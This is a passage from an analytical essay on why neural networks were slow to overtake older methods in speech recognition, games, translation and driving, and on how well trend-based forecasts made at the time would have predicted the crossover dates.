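Even with 200 million weights, a network with one hidden layer beat the Gaussian system on the first test but lost on the second. That network had 80 times as many weights as SPRACH's largest, which also had one hidden layer. Going from one hidden layer to five at the smallest size reduced the error on the first test by 5.2 points, while making a one-layer network more than five times larger reduced it by only 1.5.

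These results are evidence against computing power as the whole explanation. Spreading the same number of weights over more layers takes no more arithmetic per training example, so a speech group could have tried it in 1998. But Hinton recalled that, outside convolutional networks, people had rarely got several hidden layers to do anything impressive. They had used small networks, often with starting weights that were too small, and many concluded that extra layers were useless.

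However, the smallest network in the comparison had 36 million weights, 14 times as many as SPRACH's. Depth may help much less in a network as small as SPRACH's. Nobody seems to have trained a deep network with 2.5 million weights on the 1998 recordings, although doing so would now take little compute.

The other important feature was using tied states as outputs, which Maas and colleagues describe as critical to the success of deep networks. This idea did depend on computing power, because connecting 2,048 hidden units to 8,725 outputs takes about 18 million weights, seven times as many as SPRACH's largest network had in total.

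Most of the newer training techniques made little difference. A recent optimiser and the classical one both reached an error rate of 20.6%. Changing how much of each step the classical optimiser carries over into the next mattered more, lowering the error from 22.8% to 20.6%. On a smaller training set of 300 hours, dropout reduced the error by 0.2 to 0.4 points, and convolutional networks did no better than ordinary ones.

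### Designs that pay off only at scale

Depth and tied states raise the possibility that a better design looks no better on a small computer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in networks that predict the next piece of a text, comparing an LSTM, a type of recurrent network from 1997, with a transformer, which replaced it after 2017. A transformer uses attention to relate all the words of a passage directly, while an LSTM carries information forward one word at a time.

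Researchers have measured a new design's advantage by how much more compute the old design needs to match its performance. If this factor is always 5, they can find it on any computer. But the factor can also grow with compute. Suppose two designs have equally large errors at one unit of compute. The old one halves its error whenever compute grows a thousandfold, and the new one whenever it grows a hundredfold. To halve the error once, the old design needs 1,000 units and the new one 100, so the advantage is 10. To halve it three times, they need 10^9 and 10^6 units, so the advantage is 1,000. Below one unit, the new design is worse.

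Gundlach and colleagues trained networks with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the fitted curves to 2023 levels of compute gave a factor of 352 for an early form of transformer. By contrast, smaller improvements such as new optimisers and activation functions gave about the same benefit at every size, usually less than a factor of two each.

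The measured increase from 7.9 to 29 is good evidence that the advantage grows. The factor of 352 is much less certain, because it comes from extending the curves far beyond the experiments. It also depends on how well the researchers had tuned the LSTM, and they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. The measured increase is still enough to support their practical conclusion that some of the best designs may look unremarkable in small experiments, and that people may find out how good they are only by spending a great deal on computing.

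*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and expresses an extreme form of it as

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithm and *T* is the training compute. If *A* is 100 and *T* is 10, capability is 100, and a better algorithm changes nothing. If *T* rises to 1,000, capability is 100,000, and doubling *A* doubles it. But the paper also suggests that causation may run the other way. Researchers may have found designs that suit large computers because they were working with ever larger computers.

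The same kind of selection could have operated in the 1990s, when researchers who tested methods on small computers would have kept those that did well there, such as Gaussian mixtures and tables of phrases. In Karpathy's exercise, a miniature transformer for images with about as many parameters as the 1989 network could not match the old convolutional design. Someone who had invented the transformer in 1989 and tested it on digits would have had little reason to continue.

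### Hardware lotteries and benchmark pressure

In two further explanations, the research environment caused the delay. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Its main example is deep learning. Backpropagation and convolutional networks existed by 1989, but ordinary processors were badly suited to them. A network spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers, which these processors had to fetch from memory through a single narrow channel.

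Companies had little reason to build specialised chips, because general-purpose chips improved so quickly that they soon overtook any special design. Graphics processors were an exception because people bought them for video games, and in the 2000s researchers discovered that they were also good at training networks. Hooker compares a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats with a 2013 paper in which the same task took two cores and four graphics processors.

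Software could have the same effect. Hooker points out that most AI researchers used the languages Lisp and Prolog, which suited logical rules better than networks. But a determined group could overcome this inconvenience. LeCun and Léon Bottou had written a neural network simulator in Lisp by 1988, and the laboratory used it to train its 1989 digit network.

Bourlard, one of the inventors of the hybrid recogniser, blamed the way the speech community judged new work. He made this argument in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates* (1995), and Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) developed it at length under the same title. Researchers normally pursue whatever reduces the word error rate. But engineers had tuned the leading systems for years, so almost any sufficiently different approach would raise the error rate at first. Researchers who abandon everything that does so can only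 keep refining the approach they already have. Bourlard compared this to getting stuck in a local minimum, a valley from which every small step leads uphill although a deeper valley lies elsewhere.

The neural speech groups put this into practice. *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate* (Morgan, Ellis and colleagues, 1999) described a new way of analysing sound that imitated some properties of human hearing. Robinson and colleagues reported a test in which a network using this method had an error rate of 29.7%, compared with 27.2% for their existing recurrent networks. Someone who looked only at those two numbers would have dropped the new method. Averaging the two kinds of network lowered the error rate to 25.4%, because they made different mistakes. Almost all the improvement came on noisy or informal speech.

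Neither explanation is enough for speech, however, because these groups had both special hardware and time. Nelson Morgan and his colleagues built the Ring Array Processor of 1989 for neural networks, though Hooker mistakenly lists it among machines designed for logic programming. The SPRACH partners trained their recurrent networks on a version with 28 signal processors, and used a second purpose-built machine for the 21-day training run. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues in reply to Hooker that researchers can influence hardware as well as adapt to it. The hybrid groups had influenced theirs and had public funding for much of the decade, but they still trailed in the 1998 evaluation.

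Special hardware also had limits. Lack of memory restricted the recurrent networks to an internal state of 256 numbers. The ordinary consumer graphics card that Cireşan used in 2010 adjusted weights up to nine times as fast as the purpose-built machine of 1998. This supports Hooker's point about the economics of special chips, but it also makes a hardware lottery hard to tell apart from a plain shortage of computing power.

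More patience with high error rates would probably have helped only if researchers had used it to try different networks. The hybrid groups did persist, but mostly with networks that had one hidden layer and a few dozen outputs. Later results from Maas and colleagues suggest that a network with one hidden layer would have struggled against Gaussian systems even with far more weights. Slow hardware is also harder to blame because learned methods won at backgammon, Othello, protein structure prediction and cheque reading on computers of the same period.

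### Five signs compared

Those successes make it possible to look for signs that separated the winners from the losers. The table scores all eight cases by what people had achieved during the 1990s, or by 1988 to 1993 for proteins, on five questions:

- Did a complete system beat the leading systems on a shared test?
- Did results keep improving as people enlarged the network, the data or the amount of practice?
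- Was each decision cheap enough to compute under normal time limits?
- Could the method use the improvements that engineers had built around its rival, such as speaker adaptation or deep search?
- Did the same method also win on a second task?

| Case | Full-system win | Gains with scale | Affordable decisions | Rival's add-ons | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, lost | Once, narrowly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
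| Translation, lost | No | Only on toy sentences | No | No | No |
| Chess, lost | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Go, lost | No | Not tested at full size | No | Partly | No |
| Backgammon, won | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Othello, won | Yes | Not measured | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protein structure, won | Yes | Yes, from 1993 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Digits and cheques, won | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

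Some of these scores need explaining. Speech counts as affordable because the SPRACH partners had a version that ran in real time on an ordinary PC, though it made about a quarter more errors than their full system. Chess and Go networks could in principle use the same search as their rivals, but they ran too slowly to benefit much. TD-Gammon used its predecessor's hand-made features and a short search. For proteins, the important addition was the alignment of related sequences, which the network could take directly as input.

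The two signs that best fit the outcomes were a clear win by a complete system and access to the rival's add-ons. All four winners had both, and none of the losers did. All the winners could also make decisions with the computing power available, but so could the speech networks. Continued gains with scale do not distinguish winners from losers, since speech and chess networks were still improving when people stopped working on them. Such gains may be more useful for predicting whether a method will eventually win than when. Success on a second task was too rare to be a useful sign, because requiring it would have ruled out three of the four winners.

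People could have checked most of this at the time. They could work out how much computation a decision took by counting operations, as Thrun did for chess in 1995. Competitions and evaluations produced the full-system results, although a small test could mislead, as the narrow European win in speech did. Only people who knew the rival method well could see which add-ons were available, and the most important one in speech, MLLR, did not appear until 1995.

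Showing that results improved with scale took a deliberate experiment and a lot of computing. Robinson and colleagues trained networks for speech in four sizes on four amounts of data, from about 9 to 74 hours. Across the whole range, enlarging the network and the data together gave the best results. This answered the worry that their simple networks could not use large amounts of speech, and it was why they went on to the 21-day run.

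Eight cases are very few. A sign that marks four of the eight at random has a 1 in 70 chance of marking exactly the four winners. A perfect fit would be fairly strong evidence for a single sign chosen in advance, but these signs come from comparing cases whose outcomes were already known. Someone who tried 70 meaningless signs of this kind would expect one to fit perfectly. A few of the scores are also judgement calls, such as counting the 1995 speech result as less than a clear win.

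The signs are not independent either. In chess, each decision took so much computation that the network could not search deeply, so a single weakness counts against it twice. All four winners also had small tasks, which the table does not show. A backgammon position, a window of 13 amino acids or an image of a single digit fits into a few hundred inputs, and a network that small was practical in 1990.

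## What would a trend-based forecast have said at the time?

The signs that separated winners from losers in the 1990s don't show when a method would win. To estimate that, a forecaster could have extended trends in measurements such as error rates, playing strength or computer speed. For speech recognition, one reasonable calculation from 1998 data puts the crossover in 2012, when it happened. Other reasonable calculations from the same data give dates from 2005 to 2034, or no crossover at all.

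### How to make the forecast

A fair test uses only figures that people had on the forecast date, and extends the trends in both the learned method's results and the incumbent's. The outcome is the date when the learned method would overtake the incumbent, "never" if the trends don't meet, or "no forecast" if there is no series of results to extend.

For error rates, the calculation is short. If the challenger's error is *E*c and the incumbent's is *E*i, and they fall at yearly rates *r*c and *r*i, the wait in years is

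*T* = ln(*E*c / *E*i) / (*r*c − *r*i)

If the incumbent improves as fast as the challenger or faster, the answer is "never".

Few people published trend-based forecasts for learned methods at the time. Except where a forecaster is named, the dates below are reconstructions from the old figures. Anyone reconstructing a forecast already knows the outcome and can easily pick assumptions that lead to it, so it matters how far the date moves when the assumptions change.

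### The speech measurements of 1998

The best series from the period is in *Size matters*, by Ellis and Morgan (1999) of the neural speech group in Berkeley. They studied how word error rate depended on network size, the amount of training speech and training time. They used the SPRACH project's simple feedforward design, with one hidden layer, a window of nine frames and 54 outputs, one for each class of phone. They trained networks on all 16 combinations of hidden layer size (500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 units) and amount of broadcast news (9.25, 18.5, 37 and 74 hours).

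When training time is limited, a larger network has to be trained on less speech. Ellis and Morgan found that the best compromise was about 25 training patterns per parameter. Each pattern was one 16-millisecond frame with its neighbours, so 74 hours of speech supplied about 16 million patterns. Each hidden unit had 9 × 13 = 117 connections from the inputs and 54 to the outputs, so the 4,000-unit network had about 680,000 weights, or about 24 patterns per weight. Doubling both the network and the amount of speech keeps that ratio but takes four times as much arithmetic.

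They also noticed that such doublings brought smaller gains for the largest systems. This warning is easy to miss in the series of networks that Ellis (1998) lists in *Broadcast News*, which led to SPRACH's competition network. These networks used a second description of the sound, with 28 numbers per frame. The last column gives the error when the group averaged each network's outputs with those of its own recurrent networks.

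| Hidden units | Training speech | Version of the labels | Training time | Error alone | Error combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 hours | First | 4 days | 39.4% | 29.9% |
| 2,000 | 37 hours | Second | 4 days | 38.6% | 30.4% |
| 4,000 | 74 hours | Second | 7 days | 35.3% | 29.3% |
| 8,000 | 142 hours | Fourth | 21 days | 31.6% | 26.8% |

From the second row to the fourth, two doublings lowered the network's own error from 38.6% to 31.6%, a reduction of about 9.5% per doubling. In the official evaluation that year, SPRACH's error averaged 20.9% over the two test sets and IBM's averaged 13.5%. If every doubling keeps removing 9.5% of the errors and IBM's system doesn't improve, SPRACH needs 4.4 doublings to catch up. Each doubling requires four times the computing power, which takes three years to arrive if computing power doubles every 18 months. Closing the gap would therefore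 take 13 years from the end of 1998, so SPRACH would catch up at the start of 2012.

### Changing the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the calculation | Crossover |
|---|---|
| None | 2012 |
| Computing power doubles every 24 months | 2016 |
| Use only the first doubling, when the labels stayed the same | 2013 |
| Use the errors of the combined system | 2019 |
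| Use the combined system and only the first doubling | 2034 |
| Use the measured training days instead of the arithmetic | 2006 |
| Half of the gap disappears when networks learn to adapt to speakers | 2005 |
| The incumbent's error falls by 1% a year | 2017 |
| The incumbent's error falls by 2% a year | 2032 |
| Gains start at 8.5%, and each is 90% of the one before | 2018 |
| Gains start at 8.5%, and each is 80% of the one before | Never |

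Only four of these eleven dates lie within five years of 2012. Two are earlier, and five are later or "never".

The second doubling had an unfair advantage. The group relabelled its recordings each time it had a better recogniser, and the largest network trained on labels two versions newer than those used for the other networks. Robinson and colleagues credit part of that network's improvement to the newer labels. The first doubling, with no change of labels, removed 8.5% of the errors, and the second removed 10.5%. Ellis and Morgan had found that gains were shrinking at that size, so better labels may well have hidden the slowdown.

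The combined error is arguably the fairer one to extend, since SPRACH entered a combination of networks in the evaluation. It fell by only 6.1% per doubling, because the recurrent networks had already corrected some of the mistakes that a larger feedforward network would avoid. The first doubling lowered the combined error by 1.1 points, but the test had only about 5,900 words, so chance could move each error rate by about 0.6 points. A forecast of 2034 based on this one difference is therefore very unreliable.

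Extrapolating from training days gives an early date because the largest of these networks took only about 5 times as long to train as the smallest, not 16 times. Larger networks probably made better use of the parallel hardware, but a group can gain that efficiency only once. The 2005 date is based on Robinson and colleagues' remark that much of the gap came from the lack of speaker adaptation. It assumes that someone would soon solve that problem, but nobody did.

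The forecast depends most on the incumbent's rate of improvement. In this calculation, the hybrid's error would fall by about 3.3% a year, so an incumbent that improved faster than that would stay ahead for good. In 1998, a forecaster had little basis for choosing between 1% and 4% a year for the incumbent, because the official tests changed from year to year.

Because the tests changed, a forecaster could have tracked the ratio between the two approaches' error rates. In the 1993 evaluation, the Cambridge hybrid made 1.55 times as many errors as the best Gaussian system. In the European comparison of 1995, it was slightly ahead. In 1998, SPRACH again made 1.55 times as many errors as IBM's system. A forecaster in 1995 would have concluded that hybrids had overtaken Gaussian systems. By 1998, comparing the first ratio with the last would have led a forecaster to conclude that hybrids would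 never do so.

Better data on the incumbent appeared soon afterwards, and Katja Grace later collected it in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a survey of how fast computer performance improves. Two studies of leading broadcast news recognisers, from 2000 and 2002, found that the error rate fell by a fixed number of percentage points each time the amount of training speech doubled. In 2003 the speech researcher Roger K. Moore extrapolated such trends and found that the error rate would reach zero with between 600,000 and 10 million hours of training speech.

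Suppose IBM's 13.5% corresponds to 142 hours of speech, and the incumbent reaches zero error at 10 million hours, the slower of Moore's estimates. The incumbent's error then falls by about 0.8 points with each of 16 doublings in the amount of speech. If that amount doubles every three years for both methods, after 15 years the hybrid's error is 12.6% and the incumbent's is 9.3%. In this forecast, the hybrid never catches up. Adding good information about the incumbent made the forecast worse, because the incumbent's progress later slowed.

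By 2012, Moore thought that error rates on conversations were levelling off at 20% to 50%, although a deep network had reached 18.5% on telephone conversations the year before. The levelling off was evidence about the established method and made it more likely that another method would overtake it, but it was easy to mistake for a limit on the task itself.

### The right date by the wrong route

In the central forecast, the hybrid would have won after 4.4 doublings. By then it would have trained on about 3,000 hours of speech, with a single hidden layer of about 170,000 units and about 50 million weights. Its training would have taken over 400 times as much arithmetic as in 1998.

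Microsoft's 2011 network had 45 million weights, close to the forecast. It reached its result with about 300 hours of speech, a tenth of the forecast amount. Ten passes through that speech would have taken about 50 times the arithmetic of SPRACH's largest run. The network had seven hidden layers and 9,304 outputs, whereas the forecast assumed one hidden layer and 54 outputs.

Maas and colleagues consider modern speech networks quite similar to the older ones, with more computing power, more data and better training, so it was reasonable to extend the old curve. But even with 200 million weights, their single-layer networks did worse than a Gaussian system on the harder of two tests. A hybrid that had improved only along the 1998 curve might not have won in 2012.

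The forecast also overestimated the growth in computing power. Doubling every 18 months would have made hardware roughly 200 times faster between 1998 and 2010. The graphics card that set a record on handwritten digits in 2010 adjusted weights only about nine times as fast as the special-purpose machine of 1998, though that machine had been far ahead of ordinary computers. A better design needed less computing power than the forecast assumed, so the two errors cancelled out, but a forecaster could not have predicted this from the 1998 data.

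### Go, from 1997 to 2014

Go has a much longer series of results, because people had been testing programs against human players since the 1980s. The results are measured in handicap stones, the extra stones that the weaker side places at the start. Grace's survey follows the Ing challenges, which offered larger prizes to programs that could beat strong teenagers with smaller handicaps. Programs improved by just under one stone per year, but unevenly. The handicap once fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and another time it didn't change for three years.

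computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* converts such matches to a single scale. It counts one amateur rank as one stone and treats a top professional as an amateur 9 dan. At the end of 1997, three young players of about 6 dan each gave the leading program, Handtalk, an 11-stone handicap. One won and two lost, so Handtalk's strength was about 6 kyu. From there to 9 dan is 14 ranks. At one rank per year, a program would have matched the best professionals at the end of 2011.

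The conversion is rough because it assumes that a stone is worth the same at every level, mixes several national rating systems, and ignores differences in hardware. A 2014 event used laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo's match in October 2015 used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors.

A forecaster in 2006 would have been much more pessimistic. The best hand-written Go programs were still at about 6 kyu, so a trend line from 1997 to 2006 is flat. There was also little reason to expect more computing power to help, since according to computer-go.info, faster processors hardly improved Go programs between about 2000 and 2006.

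Monte Carlo tree search changed that within a year. By 2011 the program Zen had reached 4 dan, nine ranks higher than the best programs of 2006. At that rate, the remaining five ranks would take less than three years. Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, published an extrapolation in 2011 and expected programs to overtake the best people in 2015.

Progress then seemed to slow down. In March 2013 and again in March 2014, Crazy Stone beat a Japanese professional with a handicap of four stones. On the computer-go.info scale, a four-stone handicap is worth 3.5 ranks, which puts the program at 5.5 dan or better. These two matches alone show no progress, but at the long-run pace of a stone per year, the program would have matched professionals without a handicap in 2017.

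| Forecast made | Basis | Top human level |
|---|---|---|
| 1997, Piet Hut | Judgement | A hundred years or more |
| End of 1997, reconstruction | One rank per year | 2011 |
| 2006, reconstruction | No progress since 1997 | Never |
| 2007, Feng-hsiung Hsu | Growth in search speed | By 2017 |
| 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita | Trend in program strength | 2015 |
| 2011, reconstruction | Nine ranks since 2006 | 2014 |
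| March 2014, reconstruction | One rank per year | 2017 |
| 2014, Rémi Coulom | Judgement | About 2024 |

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. Grace (2020) prefers 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player Ke Jie (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). The choice of year makes little difference to the scores.

Apart from "never", the two judgements in the table were the furthest out. Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, gave his in The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), shortly after Deep Blue's victory in chess. The American Go E-Journal (2014) reported that Coulom gave his to Alan Levinovitz of Wired, for an article whose title described Go as the game that computers still couldn't win. Coulom said "maybe ten years", adding that he did not like to make predictions. When DeepMind announced its first victory, Silver and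 Hassabis (2016) likewise recalled in *AlphaGo* that experts had expected it to take at least another ten years.

These experts had reason to be cautious, and Coulom's estimate made sense for the method he knew, tree search. Doubling a Go program's computing power added around 100 Elo points, and less at higher levels, according to Grace's survey. On DeepMind's scale, AlphaGo was almost 1,000 points above the best earlier programs. With faster hardware alone, tree search would have needed at least ten doublings, or 15 years, to close that gap.

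Some observers therefore thought AlphaGo had arrived a decade ahead of the trend. It was that far ahead of what tree search could gain from hardware and of what experts expected, but not of the trend in the best program's strength against people. From Handtalk in 1997 to the match with Lee Sedol, programs gained 14 ranks in 18 years, or about 0.8 per year. This is the same pace as in the Ing challenges, despite a nine-year standstill and two changes of method.

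Part of AlphaGo's jump also came from the larger effort behind it. Most earlier Go programs were the work of one or two people or a small university group, while DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20 and far more hardware. A trend line fitted to the small teams' results was bound to underestimate AlphaGo.

### A good date for the wrong method

Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, made the most detailed prediction. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he argued that a machine could play Go at world-champion level within ten years by searching as Deep Blue had. He estimated that a single modern chip could be 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue, that using 480 such chips would add another factor of 100, and that ten years of hardware progress would add a third factor of 100. Together, these gains would produce a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue, searching more than 100 trillion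 positions per second.

To show that this would be enough, Hsu relied on alpha-beta pruning and a second method, in which the program checks what would happen if a player passed. If the position is still good, the program can skip most of the work on that line of play. Together, the two methods reduce the number of moves to examine at each turn to about the fourth root of the total. Hsu estimated that a search the size of Deep Blue's could then look 12 half-moves ahead in Go.

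The remaining problem was evaluating positions. A program may have to search between 1,000 and a million positions to decide whether one group of stones will survive, and a game often has more than ten such groups at once. Hsu hoped to store each answer and reuse it until a nearby move made it invalid. If that worked, scoring one position would take up to a million steps, and the extra speed would be enough to handle them.

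Hsu predicted the date correctly but was wrong about almost everything else. He expected brute force to win and doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play a significant part. AlphaGo used a Monte Carlo search guided by neural networks, and it examined far fewer positions than Deep Blue had. Judged only by its date, the forecast was a success, but it would have been bad advice for someone deciding which research to fund in 2007.

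The same problem affects every Go forecast in the table. The trend against human players shows when some program may reach the top, but not whether that program will use a neural network. Forecasting that requires a separate series of results for neural programs, and hardly any such results existed for the full board before 2014. The best neural programs of the 1990s had reached about 13 kyu.

A forecast for neural networks in Go became possible in December 2014, when Google researchers published results for move-predicting networks of several sizes. Each doubling of the number of layers added about 270 Elo points, based on the networks' games against GNU Go. The largest network won 11% of its games against a tree search with 100,000 roll-outs per move, which put it about 360 points behind. If the number of layers doubled every 18 months and tree search did not improve, the networks would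 catch up in two years, by the end of 2016.

Tree search would also have gained from faster hardware. In the same experiment, the network won 47% of its games when the tree search had only 10,000 roll-outs. This suggests that ten times the computing power added about 340 points, or 100 per doubling, which agrees with Grace's figure. Subtracting this from the network's gains moves the date to early 2018. DeepMind did it in 2015, partly by combining the two methods instead of waiting for one to beat the other.

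### Backgammon and chess

TD-Gammon 1.0 lost an average of 0.25 points per game to strong players in 1991, and version 2.0 lost 0.18 in 1992. A straight line through those two results reaches parity in 1995, and version 2.1 came close to parity in 1993. The matches were so short that the agreement between the forecast and the 1993 result is partly luck, but the forecast would have been useful.

None of this predicted when learned methods would win at chess. The backgammon series measures how quickly a network learns backgammon, which cannot be converted into chess strength, so a trend-based forecast for chess needed data from chess. A forecaster who expected chess to follow backgammon within a few years was relying on an analogy between the two games.

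Sebastian Thrun's NeuroChess provided data for such a forecast in 1995. It played GNU-Chess with both programs looking two half-moves ahead, and won 215 of the first 2,000 games and 101 of the next 400. Its Elo deficit shrank from about 370 points to 190. At that pace, it would have drawn level after roughly another 1,100 games, which would have taken at most a week or so.

This leaves out the network's slowness, which would have reduced its search by about 2.6 half-moves under equal time limits. Hsu put the value of a half-move at 200 to 300 rating points, so the deficit including slowness was 700 to 1,000 points. At the same pace, closing it would have taken 5,000 to 6,500 games, less than three times as many as in the original experiment. According to Grace, the best chess programs gained about 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007, so the incumbent's progress hardly matters over such a short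 period.

The forecast therefore puts the crossover in 1995 or 1996, more than 20 years too early. AlphaZero needed 44 million games. Learning curves usually rise quickly at first and then bend, and Thrun's run ended too early to show where its curve would bend. NeuroChess had one short run against a program that was not the best available, whereas the speech series covered a range of network sizes and used an official test to measure the gap.

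### Translation had no series

A trend-based forecast for translation was not possible in 1997. The neural networks and the statistical systems had no test in common, so nobody could measure the gap between them or project it forward.

A forecast could also be based on computing power, but only with hindsight. The neural translators of 2014 had almost 4,800 times as many parameters as the largest network of 1997. That is about 12 doublings, which would take 18 years at one doubling every 18 months and gives a date of 2015, only a year late. But nobody in 1997 knew how large the network had to be. The 2014 network also trained on 12 million sentence pairs instead of 3,000. Counting one pass through each set, this adds another 12 doublings and moves the date to 2033. Its builders succeeded sooner because they used several graphics processors at once, and these had improved faster than ordinary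 computers for this kind of work.

The series of neural networks' translation scores on a public test began only in 2014, when a group of networks came within about two points of the best English-French system. Forecasters could have used that series, but it would have given them at most two years' notice.

Before that, the available trend pointed to stagnation. In Grace's survey, the computer scientist Ernest Davis describes a common pattern in language processing and vision. A trivial method does fairly well, moderate work brings a clear improvement, a great deal of data and tuning brings a little more, and then progress becomes very slow. He recalls a translation researcher whose BLEU score was 0.37 when the competition had 0.35, and a colleague explaining that even two points were hard to gain.

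Grace found steeply diminishing progress in machine learning in general. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, later added a note that her figures stopped in 2013 and that machine learning had since sped up. She described the data accurately, but most of it came from methods that neural networks were about to replace.

### Scoring the rules

In the table, a forecast is a near hit if the date it gave was within five years of the event, an early alarm if the date was more than five years too early, and a miss if the date was more than five years too late or the forecast was "never". For speech, the table uses the central calculation. For Go, it uses the win over Lee Sedol, except where it compares networks with tree search.

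| Rule | Early alarms | Misses | Near hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the gap between rivals in official tests | Speech, 1995 | Speech, 1998 | None |
| Extend the challenger's gains from size or practice, with the incumbent standing still | Chess, 1995 | None | Speech, 1998; Go networks, 2014 |
| The same, with the incumbent improving | Chess, 1995 | Speech, 2003 | Go networks, 2014 |
| Extend strength against people, whatever the method | None | Go, 2006 | Backgammon, 1992; Go, 1997, 2011 (twice) and 2014 |
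| Extend hardware to a required speed | None | None | Go, 2007 |
| Expect success on one game to carry over to the next | Chess and Go, 1995 | None | None |
| Expert judgement | None | Go, 1997 and 2014 | None |

Translation is missing because no rule gives a forecast for it in 1997. This is a serious limitation, because a forecaster who followed only measured series could have said nothing about a design that took over the field 19 years later.

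Extrapolating programs' strength against human players produced the most accurate forecasts. Human ability stays nearly constant, so it provides a consistent measure over decades, even as programs change completely. The method's one failure came from using only the nine years before 2006 instead of the whole record. But three of the five near hits date from 2011 or later, when only a very bad forecast would have been off by more than five years. The method also doesn't predict which kind of program will win, which someone choosing between a learned method and its rival would need to know.

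Extrapolating how much a learned method gains from scale can identify it as the eventual winner, and this approach also gave the most accurate date in speech. But small changes in the assumptions moved that date by decades, and the same approach gave the worst premature forecast in chess. It worked better where researchers had deliberately varied the network's size, as in speech and in Go in 2014, than where they had only tracked one network during training.

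Allowing for the incumbent's progress is correct in principle, but it did not make the forecast dates more accurate here. In speech, it turned a nearly correct forecast into a wrong one, and in Go it moved the forecast from one year late to more than two years late. Both incumbents were about to run into difficulties that were not visible in their past results. With so few cases, the lack of improvement may be chance. Chess programs kept gaining about 50 rating points a year for two decades, and ignoring that in a long forecast would have caused a large error.

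Later experience gives modest support to extrapolation. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, published forecasts for AI progress in 2017 and then graded them. His Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), was 0.22. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. He did best on subjects he knew well and where he could extend a measured series. He did worse where he had relied on a few enthusiastic experts or on a sense that a field was fashionable, much as people had with neural networks around 1990.

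## Do the same signs sort recent contests correctly?

The five signs came from contests whose results were already known, so a fairer test is to apply them to contests that played no part in choosing them. Neural networks have recently competed with older methods in driving, weather forecasting, and prediction from tables of mixed data, such as bank or hospital records. The signs clearly favour the neural network only in weather forecasting, which is also the only one of the three contests it has clearly won. The table scores each method as it stood at the date given.

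| Method and date | Full-system win | Gains with scale | Affordable decisions | Rival's add-ons | Second task | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering network, 1989 | No | Not tested | Yes | No | No | Lost to engineered systems in 2005 and 2007 |
| End-to-end driving, 2026 | No | No independent test | Yes | Partly | Yes | Undecided |
| Learned weather models, 2023 | Yes | Not measured separately | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ahead on most measures |
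| Neural networks on tables, 2021 | Only in some tests | Unclear | Yes | Partly | Yes | About level with boosted trees |
| Pre-trained network on tables, 2025 | On small tables | Not tested | On small tables | Yes | Yes | Slightly ahead on small tables |

Success on a second task is no longer a useful sign. By the 2020s neural networks had won in speech, translation and games, so every new neural network meets this criterion.

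### ALVINN

In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University trained a small neural network to steer a converted Chevrolet van. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a network with 1,217 inputs, 29 hidden units and 46 outputs. The inputs were a camera image of 30 × 32 points, a coarser image from a laser range finder, and a single value recording whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. The network used only the blue part of the camera image, which gave the strongest contrast between the road and its surroundings. Of the outputs, 45 stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The network had about 37,000 weights.

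For each training image, the target was 1.00 for the correct direction and 0.89, 0.61, 0.32 and 0.10 for directions one to four steps away on either side, so training penalised small errors less than large ones. It was hard to collect a wide enough variety of real images, so Pomerleau wrote a program that drew artificial roads, with nearly 200 settings for features such as width, curvature and shadows. After 40 passes through 1,200 of these images, the network came within two steps of the correct direction on about 90% of new artificial ones. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through the campus woods at half a metre per second, in sunny autumn weather.

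The university's best conventional vision program had driven the same path about as accurately at twice the speed, on a faster computer. Its developers had spent many months programming and tuning it, while the network trained in half an hour, not counting the work on the road generator. A later version of the network learned to imitate a human driver in under five minutes. Pomerleau reports in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that it could handle unpaved roads and roads with several lanes.

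ALVINN needed little computing power to run, but it had none of the other signs. Pomerleau had compared it with one rival on one path, and it only followed the road. He planned to make it stop for obstacles or steer around them later. He also foresaw that a network learning from a good driver would get few examples of how to recover from a mistake, because good drivers seldom drift off course.

The signs would have correctly counted against an early takeover by learned methods. DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a desert race in 2005 and a race through mock city streets in 2007. Stanford University's car Stanley won the first and Carnegie Mellon's Boss won the second. Both relied largely on hand-designed software, with separate programs for finding obstacles, estimating the car's position and planning a path, although Stanley also used its laser readings to learn what drivable ground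 looked like in its camera images. These races launched modern research on self-driving cars, according to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023).

### Robotaxis in 2026

Google started its self-driving project, now the company Waymo, in 2009. The project began with many specialised modules, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for telling when a traffic light turned green. Waymo has since merged them into a few large neural networks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system whose parts pass learned vectors to one another, so backpropagation can train them together. The system also produces an explicit list of objects, lanes and other road features. A separate onboard program uses such information to check each planned path before the car follows it.

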